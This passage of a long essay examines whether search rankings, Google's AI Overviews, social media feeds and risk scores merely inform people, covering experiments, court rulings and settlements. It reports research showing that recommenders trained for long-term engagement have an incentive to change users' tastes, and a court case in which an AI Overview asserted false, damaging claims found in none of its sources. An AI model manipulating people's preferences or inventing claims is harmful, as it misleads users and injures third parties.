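|---|---|---|---|
| *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* | 4,556 | Biased order, candidates | 20% or more |
| Replication of 2017 | 3,600 in all | Biased order, no warning | 39.0% |
| | | Biased order, short warning | 22.1% |
| | | Biased order, detailed warning | 13.8% |
| Epstein and Li | 1,137 in all | Biased order, artificial intelligence | 25.0% |
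| | | Biased order, fracking | 30.9% |
| | | Biased order, being gay | 17.8% |
| Epstein and colleagues | 1,736 in all | Biased answer box | Up to 38.6% |
| | | One biased spoken answer | More than 40% |
| | | Several spoken answers, same bias | More than 65% |

The warnings are relevant to step 2, the claim that the recipient is free to accept or reject the information. The ranking still influenced people who had read a detailed warning, even though they were free to discount the order of the results and had a reason to do so. Only alternating pages for and against each candidate removed the effect completely. Noticing the bias without a warning may not protect people either. Epstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that the few people who notice it tend to move even further in its direction, perhaps because they take the order as a judgment of the candidates.

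The results for single answers suggest that influence grows as the system does more of the reading for the user. Answer boxes made people search for less time and click on fewer results, and spoken answers gave them nothing to click on. A shift of 65% would take a candidate from 50 supporters out of 100 to more than 82.

### How far do these results apply outside the laboratory?

The experiments deliberately used people who were easy to influence. Many of the American participants had to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the main candidates in Australia's 2010 election. In the first answer-box experiment, people rated their familiarity with Gillard at 1.79 on a scale from 1 to 10, and with Abbott at 2.33. For someone who knows almost nothing about either politician, a few web pages make up most of the evidence, so we should expect them to have some effect. One of the 2015 experiments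 partly addresses this objection. It recruited 2,150 undecided voters in India during the country's 2014 election, and the ranking influenced them too, but less.

The participants also searched in one sitting, on an unfamiliar engine, and gave their opinion again immediately afterwards. Real voters have weeks to forget what they read, see the other side's advertisements and argue with their families. Because participants answered the same question just before and just after searching, they may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

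Another weakness is that the biased rankings were almost entirely one-sided at the top, which real results seldom are. *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023) reports what volunteers saw on Google during two American elections. The volunteers' own choices were more partisan than the results Google showed them. So the mock-engine experiments show what a biased ranking could do, but they don't show that any company has produced one. Epstein's group sometimes goes further, as when it writes that Google "might have" suppressed negative search suggestions to help Hillary Clinton in 2016, but its experiments on rankings are not evidence for that.

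Evidence from ordinary life supports the more modest conclusion that order mostly affects what people look at, not how they judge it. The travel site Expedia once showed some visitors hotels in random order, which let Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, separate the effect of a hotel's position from that of its quality. Hotels near the top got more clicks, but once a visitor had opened a hotel's page, its position no longer affected whether they booked.

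The order of names on a ballot can also affect people's choices. California sets that order by drawing letters of the alphabet at random, and *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) uses this lottery to measure the effect of being listed first. In general elections, it helped mainly minor-party candidates, but it helped candidates of all kinds in primaries, where voters can't use party labels to choose between them. Order seems to influence people most when they have little other information, as in the mock search engine experiments.

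The spread of ready-made answers therefore matters, because people who read only the answer see none of the alternatives. Epstein and colleagues cite estimates that 43.9% of searches ended without a click in 2016 and 64.8% in 2020. Google has since added AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model and shown above the ordinary results. For *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, the Pew Research Center (2025) followed the browsing of 900 American adults for a month. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

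Part of that gap may come from the questions rather than the summaries, since a simple question is more likely to have an answer that satisfies people at once. The 1% figure is harder to dismiss, and it matters for any company that says users can check the sources, because users almost never do.

### Neutral pointer or protected opinion?

Search companies may respond to a complaint about a result by saying that they merely point to what others have published. Separately, a US statute shields websites from liability for content that other people supply. But in disputes over the ranking itself, search companies have also won US cases with what looks like the opposite argument, that a ranking is the company's own opinion and the Constitution protects it as free speech.

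In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a federal court in Oklahoma considered PageRank, Google's score for the importance of a web page. Search King sold advertising space on pages with high scores, and it sued after Google lowered Search King's own score. It argued that a number produced by a mathematical formula is a fact that can be checked. The court held that although the calculation was objective, the result was subjective, because no score for a page's importance is the correct one. Google therefore won even though the court assumed it had lowered the score on purpose.

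In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), eight New York writers and video producers complained that the Chinese search engine Baidu had excluded their work on democracy in China from the results it showed to Americans. A federal judge in New York dismissed the case. He compared the choice of results to a newspaper editor's choice of articles, which the government may not overrule. The accusation of political bias helped Baidu, because the right to free speech protects taking a political position most strongly.

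A search company can consistently describe itself as a neutral pointer to other people's pages and say that its ranking expresses an opinion, because it didn't write the pages but did choose their order. Similarly, it would be unfair to blame a librarian for a mistake in a book she put in a display about the war, but she did choose the books and decide which one to put in the middle. The company can't consistently call the same ranking its own editorial judgment when someone wants to regulate it and a mere technical process when someone asks who is responsible for it.

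A company that defends its ranking as an opinion also gives up step 1, because it admits that it evaluates as well as informs. That brings it closer to advice on the British regulator's scale. Its protection then rests on the value of free speech, not on the claim that it contributed nothing.

The law professor James Grimmelmann offers a more useful comparison in *Speech Engines* (2014). He argues that a search engine is an adviser, rather than a pipe or a newspaper, because people come to it with their own question and want help answering it. An adviser is entitled to his own view of which plumber is best, but not to call his cousin the best if he doesn't believe it. On this account, a search company could be responsible for a dishonest ranking without being responsible for every ranking that someone else would have done differently.

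### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The librarian comparison doesn't fit an AI Overview, because Google's system writes the text itself. Munich Regional Court I (2026) had to decide whose statement such a text is, in a case brought by a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. On 20 January 2026, somebody had searched Google for the name of the publisher's online shop, Verlagshaus24, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested to people who typed in the name.

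The overview began with "Yes" and described the company as "known for dubious business practices". It listed features of the supposed scam, including subscription traps and demands for money that customers had already paid, and then advised readers what to do. A search six days later produced a similar overview. Both overviews linked the publishers to unrelated businesses. Both also cited a law firm's warning about one of those businesses, but the warning didn't mention the publishers.

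The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so they complained again through its online form. On 10 February the search still produced much the same text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, other overviews had appeared, and some expressly told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

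Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically and had not adopted it as its own. German law treats the operator of an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to any harm, liable only after somebody has told it about an obvious violation. Google wanted the same rule for AI Overviews and said the complaints had not shown an obvious violation. It also pointed to bad reviews of the publishers on other websites.

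The judges held instead that the overviews were Google's own statements, because they were in the system's own words, had a structure that none of the sources had and, "above all", contained claims that no source made. Google had also introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

The Munich Regional Court I also explained why the lenient rule for search engines should not apply to AI Overviews. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had justified that rule by saying that the internet would be unusable without search engines, and that their operators cannot investigate strangers' claims on millions of pages. Neither reason applies to AI Overviews, because people can find their way around the internet with links alone, and Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, the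 publishers might also have nobody to sue, since the owners of the cited websites had never made the false claims.

At the hearing, Google made step 2 of the information-only argument: users know they should not blindly trust AI and can use the links to check what it writes. The judges replied that German press law has long held newspapers liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article would correct it, because many people read only the front page. The overview also made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone regarded it as unreliable and had to read all the sources anyway.

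The second reply applies to many products besides Google's. Companies market summaries as a way to avoid reading the sources, so they can't easily defend themselves by assuming that people will read those sources. That defence also has a weakness the judges didn't need to mention. Checking the sources protects the reader who does it, but the injured party here was the publisher, which couldn't control whether its potential customers clicked on a link.

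Because the judges had attributed the overviews to Google, the company could in principle claim freedom of expression for them. The judges also classified the remark about dubious business practices as an opinion, which German law protects whether or not it is well founded. But they gave this protection little weight, because an algorithm had produced the opinion, so it did not express any person's conviction, and because offering AI search was mainly a commercial activity. The factual claims behind the opinion were also false. If other courts adopt this reasoning, the opinion defence that worked for PageRank will be much weaker for generated text, at least in Germany.

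The publishers won only part of their case. They also wanted to stop Google from saying that they sold subscriptions in a disreputable way, but neither overview contained that statement. At most, readers might have concluded it for themselves. The judges refused to prohibit a conclusion that readers draw freely, since a speaker cannot anticipate and reject every possible inference. They therefore accepted the reasoning behind the information-only argument, but only for what the reader had added.

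The ruling is also narrower than some headlines suggested. It is an interim injunction that prohibits Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and it awards no damages. Such an order does not depend on fault, according to the official German text (LG München I, 2026). So the judges decided that the claims were Google's statements and that it had to stop making them, but not whether anyone at Google deserved blame.

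### A different answer in Berlin

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, rejected a claim against the same kind of summary. A perfume company had objected that when users asked for cheaper imitations of its brands, the AI listed some and linked to their sellers. The judges found that the operator did not steer the summaries' content and only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content.

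The two outcomes are compatible. The perfume company relied mainly on trade mark law, which required it to show that the operator had used the brand names in its own commercial communication. A summary could be the operator's own statement without being an advertisement for imitation perfume. And unlike the publishers, the perfume company did not base its case on anything the AI had made up. But the judges' accounts of who controls the text are hard to reconcile. The Munich judges thought only Google could influence it, because Google runs the algorithms, while the Berlin judges thought the operator did not direct it.

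Both descriptions are partly right. No employee chooses the wording of a particular summary, but the company decides how the system selects and combines its sources and whether to display the result. The law firm Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that attributing every generated answer to the provider could encourage companies to block too much. That worry is reasonable for a rule requiring companies to check every answer in advance, but the Munich judges didn't impose one. They left open whether the duty to check begins only when somebody complains.

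Google announced on 12 June 2026 that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The company said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not how AI Overviews work in general. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* objects that this statement doesn't explain how to distinguish the two. It also expects Google to cite the Berlin ruling.

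Under German law, appeals over interim injunctions cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, so that court can decide this dispute only if the parties also bring a full lawsuit. It may address the underlying question sooner in another case. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, reports that a higher court in Hamm reached a similar conclusion under unfair-competition law on 12 May 2026 and gave permission to appeal.

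## Social media feeds: recommending as neutral sorting or as speech

We can judge a search engine's results by how well they answer the user's question, but people who open Instagram or X usually haven't asked one. The company picks a few dozen posts for them out of thousands, often including posts by strangers. It can still argue that it only provides information, because other people wrote the posts and users decide what to believe and do.

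### How a feed ranks posts

Early social media feeds were chronological, with the newest posts from the accounts a user followed at the top. Most platforms now rank posts by predicted engagement, which means how likely the user is to like, share or comment on a post, or how long he will probably look at it. A much simplified version of the calculation is:

score = (chance of a like × value of a like) + (chance of a comment × value of a comment)

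Suppose Tom has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it. He has an 8% chance of liking a stranger's rant about cyclists and a 6% chance of commenting. If a comment counts twice as much as a like, the photo scores 0.22 and the rant 0.20, so the photo ranks first. If a comment counts ten times as much, the photo scores 0.30 and the rant 0.68, so the rant ranks first. Somebody chose how much a comment counts, and that choice determined what Tom saw first, even though the same formula applies to both posts and nobody at the company needs to have anything against cyclists.

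A feed can also change what Tom likes. A video app might show him one kind of video on each of two evenings. He enjoys gardening videos and always watches them for ten minutes. He watches videos of quarrelling neighbours for only six minutes the first time, but he grows to like them.

| What the app shows | First evening | Second evening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening, then gardening | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
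| Quarrels, then quarrels | 6 minutes | 18 minutes | 24 minutes |

A system trained to maximise each evening's viewing separately will show Tom gardening twice, while one trained to maximise the total will show him quarrels and gain four minutes by giving him a new taste. Rewarding the total is enough to produce this result, even if the programmers never thought about Tom's tastes.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) defines three terms that apply here. An incentive is "present" if a behaviour would improve the system's performance, "revealed" if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the system actually behaves that way. Training the app on one evening at a time can hide the incentive from it, even though the behaviour would still gain the extra four minutes. Good behaviour doesn't prove that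 the incentive is hidden, because the system may have had too little data to learn to exploit it. The researchers therefore built extremely simple test environments in which they could be confident that a system would pursue any incentive revealed to it.

Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how recommenders affect simulated users. A recommender trained only for engagement scored 7.49 when judged by users' tastes at the time of each recommendation, but −0.08 when judged by their initial tastes. With a penalty for shifting users' preferences, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21. When judged by the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations, the scores were −1.09 without the penalty and 4.57 with it. This last comparison is useful because tastes change anyway, and some changes, such as coming to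 enjoy opera, do no harm.

Experiments with simulated users can't show whether any real feed has done this. But a company that trains its system for long-term engagement creates an incentive to change people's tastes, even if nobody there wants to. A company that trains only for the next click may also change them by accident.

### Experiments on real feeds

In the largest experiments on this question, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, moved some consenting users from ranked feeds to chronological ones for three months during the 2020 US election. Those users saw substantially different political content and spent less time on the platforms. But Guess and colleagues, who published the results in 2023, detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes, so the ranking did not seem to be responsible for either.

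*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) points out that switching an algorithm off only shows whether its influence disappears. People who have used a ranked feed for years may keep the opinions it gave them. To find out whether the algorithm influenced them at all, researchers also need to switch it on for people who don't use it.

The researchers didn't need X's cooperation because X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had used the chronological feed before. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who had to switch and similar people who kept their old feed.

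| Outcome | Switched to the algorithm | Switched away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

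None of the changes in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. A shortage of data can't explain the difference, because that comparison included three times as many people. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching to the algorithm moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which is a small effect but took only seven weeks.

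The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media. It also led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in their chronological feeds after the algorithm was off because people continued to follow them. This probably explains only part of the lasting influence, since fewer than one in eight of the people who switched to the algorithm followed any account the researchers counted as conservative. The results come from one platform in one summer, and the people who had previously chosen a chronological feed may differ from everyone else.

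Whether an experiment finds an effect also depends on what it measures. Neither switch on X changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

An experiment that altered the feed more selectively did change feelings about the other party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic political posts up or down in people's X feeds for ten days. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder.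 The researchers compare each effect to about three years of change in American society. But the 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and from −4.79 to −0.17, so the true effects could be close to zero. The experiment on X's own algorithm may have missed such an effect because switching the whole feed changes many things at once.

Clegg is right that users' own choices heavily shape their feeds, but these results show that the feed also influences those choices. A woman may choose to follow an activist, for example, but she might never have heard of him if the algorithm hadn't shown her his posts.

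### What courts mean by a neutral tool

Newspapers influence their readers too, so influence alone doesn't make a platform liable. American courts must also apply Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which forbids them to treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.

A service loses this protection for content that it helped to make unlawful, but not for merely providing "neutral tools". In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that a flat-sharing website wasn't protected when it required users to answer allegedly discriminatory questions, but was protected for what they chose to write in a blank box.

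The US Supreme Court took a similar view of recommendations in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), without relying on Section 230. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub accused Twitter, Facebook and Google of aiding and abetting it. They argued, among other things, that the companies' algorithms had recommended the group's posts. The judges unanimously rejected the claim, because aiding a crime requires conscious and culpable participation, and the algorithms had matched the group's posts with interested users just as they matched other content with users.

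"Neutral" here means impartial, as it does when search companies describe their rankings. Impartiality is a good defense against an accusation of helping terrorists, since it suggests that the company hadn't taken their side, but it is a weaker defense against an accusation of carelessness. If rants reliably attract more comments than holiday photos, an impartial rule that rewards comments will promote rants, and the company can foresee this.

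### Whose speech is a recommendation?

A year later, platforms won a case by arguing that they do not sort posts neutrally. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how far platforms could remove or demote users' posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court concluded that a platform makes "expressive choices" when it uses its own standards to decide which posts to display and in what order, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers those choices. The majority did not decide whether that protection extends to an algorithm that responds only to what users engage with.

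Later that year, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia used this victory against TikTok in *Anderson v. TikTok*. TikTok's algorithm had recommended "Blackout Challenge" videos, which encourage viewers to film themselves choking, to a ten-year-old girl. She tried it and died. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* recounts that the trial judge had dismissed her mother's lawsuit because he considered algorithms "tools" rather than content. The appeals court revived the lawsuit. It reasoned that a platform's selection of posts is the platform's own speech under *Moody*, and that Section 230 covers only information provided by somebody else, so the statute doesn't protect TikTok from a claim about its own recommendations.

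Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, rejects this inference because *Moody* never mentioned Section 230, and a constitutional right to arrange other people's posts doesn't turn each post into the platform's own work. Calvert is right about the posts, but the mother's complaint also concerned the suggestion that a ten-year-old should watch them, which only TikTok had made. Whether Section 230 covers that suggestion depends on whether recommending is part of publishing, and *Moody* doesn't settle that. The appeals court decided only that Section 230 didn't end the case, not that TikTok was responsible for the girl's death.

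In a brief to New York's highest court, the technology trade associations SIIA and CCIA (2026) argued both that the First Amendment protects using algorithms to make editorial decisions and that Section 230 protects using them to recommend content. These claims are more compatible than they sound, because Section 230 protects publishers, and publishers choose what to print. But a company that defends its feed as editorial can't also rely on step 1 of the information-only argument, and the same is true for search rankings.

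### The Rohingya lawsuit

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, where soldiers and civilians attacked them and drove them from their homes. Two Rohingya women sued Meta for at least $150 billion on behalf of a larger group, alleging that Facebook's design encouraged the violence. The Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) illustrates their theory with two posts, a recipe for Rohingya fish curry and a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy against Buddhists. The story attracts furious comments, so the algorithm shows it to more people. Its author enjoys the attention and writes more conspiracy stories instead of recipes.

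On this theory, the feed influenced the people who wrote the posts as well as those who read them. But the judges dismissed the case in April 2026. They held that matching users with content is publishing, even when users haven't asked for it. They also called the system of likes and comments neutral, because nothing in the complaint suggested that the algorithm treated posts against the Rohingya differently from other posts. In their view, Facebook's design might have encouraged people to post, but it hadn't contributed to what made the posts unlawful.

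All three judges said they were following precedents they disagreed with. Judge Berzon, joined by Judge Fletcher, wrote that recommending posts is more like matchmaking or direct marketing than publishing. Judge Nelson complained that the court had turned Section 230 into an "all-purpose liability shield". He expected the plaintiffs to lose even without Section 230, because he doubted that Facebook is a "product" under product liability law. The readers of the mushroom encyclopedia lost on the same issue. He also thought a modern personalised algorithm would make a better test case than Facebook's 2009 algorithm.

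The plaintiffs have asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposes the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. Meanwhile, the precedents still apply. In the Ninth Circuit's *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), decided on 3 November, a woman alleged that Instagram's recommendations connected sex traffickers with vulnerable users. Section 230 blocked that claim, but not her claim that Meta should have provided a better way to report trafficking. Meta could improve its reporting tools without necessarily monitoring what people post.

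### The Buffalo shooting

In May 2022 a gunman killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He later told a court that he "believed what I read online and acted out of hate". Survivors and victims' relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit and other companies, alleging that the companies had helped to radicalise him by designing their platforms to promote extreme content and encourage compulsive use.

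A New York appeals court dismissed the lawsuits in July 2025. Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025) reports that the majority found that both Section 230 and the First Amendment protected the recommendations, and warned that the opposite conclusion would "result in the end of the Internet as we know it".

The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a brief by a free speech organisation at Columbia University, argues that removing immunity from all recommendation algorithms would have devastating consequences for free speech online. There is a serious argument for this claim, even if it sounds exaggerated. A large platform has to put posts in some order, and it can't investigate every accusation a user makes against a politician or an employer. If it could be liable for whatever its algorithm ranked highly, the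 safest policy would be to bury or delete anything controversial, which would most hurt users with something true but unwelcome to say.

The Knight Institute would withdraw immunity from a platform that materially contributes to the alleged illegality by doing more than amplifying speech. Platforms would stay immune for decisions inseparable from publishing but could be liable for harmful design and engineering decisions. This is a reasonable compromise if courts can distinguish the two kinds of decision. TechFreedom's *Section 230 Protects Platforms from Liability for Recommendation Algorithms* denies that they can in the case of autoplay and infinite scroll, which it calls editorial decisions about how to display users' posts.

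The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, heard the case in September 2026 and decided it on 23 November. *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (Peltz, 2026) reports that the companies won by four votes to three. For Meta, Google and Reddit, the majority relied on causation rather than Section 230. It held that the gunman's actions were not a natural and foreseeable consequence of how the companies had designed their platforms, and were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain".

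Step 3 of the information-only argument is strongest here, because the gunman's act was deliberate and monstrous. The usual legal rule about intervening choices makes an exception for a defendant who supplied the motive, and the families argued something close to that. But the racist ideas came from other users' posts, and Judge Halligan, who cast the deciding vote, stressed that the families' account depended on this content. She also noted the gunman's careful planning and said she knew of no court that had held provocative content to be a legal cause of someone's violent crime.

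The court's reasoning gives platforms much less protection when they harm their own users. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, notes that a footnote limits the decision to cases like this one, where the allegedly addictive features harmed the gunman rather than the plaintiffs directly. Halligan agreed with the three dissenters that the families had properly alleged that the companies "tortiously designed addictive products", so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the complaint. She had little doubt that a plaintiff could show a sufficient connection between a platform's design and damage to young users' mental health.

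### From content to design

Thousands of lawsuits now make that claim. The plaintiffs' lawyers try to avoid Section 230 by objecting to features that work the same way whatever the posts contain. The Ninth Circuit accepted a claim of this kind in 2021, over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged young people to drive dangerously fast. The alleged danger came from the filter itself rather than from another user's post.

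One way to test such a claim is to imagine replacing all the posts with harmless ones. If infinite scroll keeps a girl awake until three in the morning, she would lose as much sleep watching cat videos, but the Buffalo gunman would probably not have become a racist by watching them. The test doesn't completely answer TechFreedom's objection, because infinite scroll would keep nobody awake if the posts were dull. But a company can put a time limit on its app without deciding which posts anyone may read.

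Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without deciding whether Section 230 applied. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services of every size will now find it harder to get lawsuits over users' speech dismissed early. That is a real problem for small websites, which may not be able to afford years of litigation even if they would eventually win.

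Several US states' claims against Meta went to trial on 18 August. Eight days later, Meta and a coalition of 51 attorneys general announced a settlement. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026), Meta will pay $12.19 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms.

Under the settlement described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will by default have a two-hour daily limit and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. These users will also be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised. Meta will stop showing them like counts, which removes part of the reward system that the Ninth Circuit called neutral in the Rohingya case.

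The settlement still needs a court's approval, and it doesn't establish that Meta broke the law. According to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the settlement doesn't directly affect lawsuits by individuals and school districts, so juries may still have to decide how much of a teenager's compulsive scrolling was her own choice.

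## Risk scores: COMPAS in court and SCHUFA at the bank

Judges and banks make decisions for a living and usually have other evidence besides a score. That makes them much better placed than a teenager with no training in resisting a feed to use the freedom that step 2 of the information-only argument relies on. Researchers who measured how often judges follow risk scores reached a very different answer from the EU's highest court, which considered how often banks follow credit scores.

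### What the scores tell a judge

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial program that American courts and prison authorities use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. It combines a person's criminal record with answers to a long questionnaire and reports each kind of risk as a number from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The scores are ranks, so an 8 means the person scored higher than about 70% of a comparison group, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending. The company that sells COMPAS treats the weights in its formula as a trade secret.

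The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, has the narrower purpose of helping a judge decide whether to release someone between arrest and trial. Its formula is public, uses nine facts about the person's age, current charge and record, and needs no interview. The judge receives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk that the person will miss a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a warning flag if the risk of violence is high. For example, a man with another charge pending, an earlier conviction and one missed hearing last year gets four of the seven possible points for the risk of missing court, which the formula converts to the six-point scale.

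Many courts add a table that turns the PSA's scores into a recommendation, such as releasing the person without requiring bail money. The judge then receives a suggested decision as well as a prediction, which is further along the scale from information to decision.

### One factor, with warnings

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His COMPAS report rated him high on all three risks it covered. The judge cited the report when he called Loomis "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

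Loomis objected that he could not challenge a formula that he wasn't allowed to see. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score alongside other factors, but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The court also required written warnings in any pre-sentence report that contains a score. They tell the judge that:

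- the formula is secret
- the scores describe groups rather than individuals
- nobody had checked the program against Wisconsin's own population
- some studies had asked whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk
- its makers designed it to help prison authorities after sentencing

The rule is hard to apply. The court allowed judges to use low scores to pick out offenders who could safely stay out of prison, but a judge who does this is also using scores to decide who goes to prison.

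The warnings give a judge reasons to distrust scores in general, but no way to tell whether Loomis's own score was too high, or by how much. In the search experiments, the ranking still had some influence even on participants who saw detailed warnings and knew which candidate it favoured.

The trial judge later said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS, in which case the score did not affect it. But judges may not know what sentence they would have given without a score. To find out whether scores affect sentences, researchers need to compare many decisions made with and without them.

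### What judges did with the scores

Kentucky provided the first large test. A 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score before setting bail and made release without bail money the default for people with low or moderate scores. Judges could override the default by giving a reason. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. If judges had always followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without paying, but about 29% were.

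The law changed how judges set bail, but it only slightly increased the share of defendants who got out before trial. That increase faded over the next few years as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial also rose a little. After accounting for different trends in different parts of the state, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

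*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examines which recommendations Kentucky judges rejected. When defendants had moderate scores, judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants than for otherwise similar white defendants. Judges in whiter counties also adopted the new default more readily. The freedom to disregard a score is supposed to protect defendants from a bad formula, but it protected some of them less than others. A score's designer can't prevent this by making the formula fair, because the unfairness arises after the judge has read the score.

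Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the effect of a recommendation from that of the score behind it. Lenient recommendations made judges considerably more likely to set lenient bail in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges can defend themselves by pointing to the recommendation if a defendant they release commits a violent crime. Experiments on blame can test whether the public accepts that excuse, but judges may rely on it even if the public does not.

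Risk scores also influenced sentencing in Virginia. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that once judges could see the scores, they gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones. Judges made a large exception for young defendants, whom the formula rated as risky because of their age, and they relied on the scores less over time.

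These studies compare different periods or different groups of defendants, so something other than the scores could explain part of the results. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoids that problem. Staff calculated the PSA for everyone in the trial, but the judge received the report in only about half the cases, depending on the last digit of the case number. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that the report had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how defendants behaved afterwards. There were some signs that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

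Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed the trial further in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The table shows how often the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation, including when the judge never saw it.

| | Report withheld | Report shown |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation: no cash. Judge: no cash | 510 | 543 |
| Recommendation: no cash. Judge: cash bail | 195 | 162 |
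| Recommendation: cash bail. Judge: cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Recommendation: cash bail. Judge: no cash | 89 | 70 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The share of defendants who had to pay cash bail hardly changed, at 36.5% without the report and 35.3% with it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested whether the report helped the judge reserve cash bail for people who would otherwise have missed court or committed a crime. They found no improvement, and always following the recommendation would have produced worse decisions than the judge's own. So the Dane County judge seems to have been right to disregard the PSA fairly often.

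This trial is the best evidence that a risk score can leave decisions mostly unchanged. But it covers only one county and a tool whose recommendations usually matched what the judge would have done anyway. If the recommendations had differed more often, there would have been more opportunity for them to change judges' minds.

### A simple measure of influence

A newspaper could truthfully report that Dane County's judge followed the algorithm three times out of four. That would be misleading, because the decision matched the recommendation seven times out of ten even when the judge hadn't seen it. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of influence. A better one is to imagine secretly reversing the score, so that a risky person looks safe or a safe person looks risky, while everything else in the file stays the same:

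influence = decisions that reversing the score would change ÷ all decisions

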